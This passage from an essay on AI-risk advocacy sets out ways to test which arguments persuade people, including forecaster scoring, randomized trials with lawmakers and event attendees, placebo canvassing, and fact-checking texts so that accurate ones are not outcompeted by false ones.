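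The advocates should also be scored on how accurately they predict the size of each argument's effect. A simple benchmark is to predict the same modest effect, say 1.5 points, for every argument, which requires no knowledge of them. An advocate whose errors are larger than the benchmark's would have done better to ignore the differences between the arguments.

Finally, to measure confidence, advocates say how likely their choice in each pair is to win the test. The Brier score is the square of the difference between this probability and what happened, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. Someone who admits ignorance by saying 50% every time scores 0.25. An advocate who is right 55% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure scores 0.37. The same advocate would score slightly below 0.25 by saying 55%.

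One study can't show whether a particular advocate is unusually good at predicting which arguments persuade people. With only ten arguments, the forecasts of someone who is guessing will often have a correlation of 0.3 or more with the results. The fifty separate texts help somewhat, and several studies would help more. Averaging over a hundred advocates doesn't solve the problem, because they would all be forecasting the same ten results.

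To test whether conversations make someone a better forecaster, the organisers could compare the advocates' forecasts with those of members of the public and a language model. A better test would be to recruit sixty new volunteers and randomly choose thirty to hold twenty conversations about AI risk before forecasting. If those thirty don't rank the arguments any better than the others, twenty conversations probably teach little about which arguments work. The volunteers could also guess how much each listener's opinion changed, and the organisers could compare those guesses with the listeners' own answers before and after the conversation.

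### Lawmakers and other small audiences

No legislature has enough members for a 10,000-person experiment. If half of lawmakers sign a statement after a briefing, an experiment comparing two ways to open the briefing would need about 390 lawmakers per opening to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in the share who sign. ControlAI held about 160 meetings in about a year and a half.

A trial with few people can detect a large effect. Suppose 10% of lawmakers would sign without a briefing and 40% would sign after one. About 30 lawmakers in each group would be enough to detect that difference. ControlAI could take the next 60 who agree to meet, randomly choose 30 to brief before the summer, brief the other 30 after it, and count each group's signatures in between. All 60 would still get a briefing, and ControlAI would learn how many signatures its meetings produce. It would have to keep close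 colleagues in the same group, because lawmakers who sign tend to tell each other.

A similar test is possible at public events. If a talk like the one Kestin and Soares studied has more applicants than seats, the organisers could allot the seats by lottery, then survey both the people who got seats and those who didn't, before and after the talk. With 90 people in each group, they could detect a difference of about 6 points, roughly the average rise at Harvard.

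A placebo helps researchers test door-to-door persuasion. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon recommend one where possible in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, and used one in a canvassing experiment. Suppose one person in five opens the door. If canvassers don't visit the control group, researchers can't tell which of its members would have opened, so they have to compare everyone, including the four fifths of the treatment group who never heard the argument. If canvassers visit both groups and talk to the control group about recycling, researchers can compare only the people who opened the door, and they need a fifth as many doors.

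Advocates who meet lawmakers have no perfect way to choose between two openings, but they can toss a coin before each meeting to pick one, record the result and pool their records with other organisations over several years. Pairing lawmakers by party and background before tossing the coin removes some of the noise. Advocates can also test openings on staffers, local councillors and former legislators, who are more numerous than lawmakers and probably more like them than the public is. In the meantime, results from the public are a starting point, and an advocate who sees a lawmaker lose interest can depart from them.

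### When a false text wins

The most serious objection to this testing is that it favors whatever persuades, whether or not it is true. In the cannabis study, the text that worked claimed that 97% of medical scientists think cannabis relieves chronic pain. Nobody has established the real share, and Landrum and colleagues borrowed the figure from messages about climate change. The statement about substantial evidence, which did not work, was accurate because it came from a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. An advocate who tested fifty texts and kept the most persuasive one could easily spread a falsehood without meaning to.

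Researchers should check the texts before the test so that a false one can't win. Every factual claim should have a source, and at least one checker should be someone who thinks the risk from AI is exaggerated, because advocates are bad at noticing errors that help their side.

The study should measure what readers believe afterwards as well as check each claim, because a text can mislead without saying anything false, for instance by quoting only the most alarming experts. After reading the text, participants could judge ten statements about AI as true or false and say how sure they are, from 50 to 100%. Ofcom scored its participants this way. A correct answer scores the stated confidence and a wrong one scores 100 minus the confidence, so somebody who is 80% sure gets 80 points if right and 20 if wrong.

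Half of the statements should be true, and the false ones should include some that exaggerate the danger, such as "Most AI researchers think extinction is more likely than not." The researchers should report results for true and false statements separately. Ofcom's best treatments made people much better at recognizing false posts, but may also have made them slightly more likely to doubt true ones, though this effect was not statistically significant. Similarly, a frightening text could teach readers to believe every alarming claim about AI, including the false ones. Advocates should drop a text that raises concern but lowers accuracy, even if it wins many signatures.

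Researchers should also ask readers to explain in their own words what the text argued. In the cannabis study, about nine in ten readers could pick out the main point from a list, but that is an easy test. If people become more worried but can't say why, the text has probably frightened them without informing them.

These measures can't show whether a higher p(doom) is more accurate, because nobody knows the true figure. The objections in the second round help a little. If an argument keeps its effect after readers have seen the best case against it, the effect doesn't depend on readers being unaware of that case.

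After the last survey, the researchers should tell participants what the study was for, correct any false statements they judged, and link to sources on both sides. Ofcom did much the same, showing its participants which posts were false.
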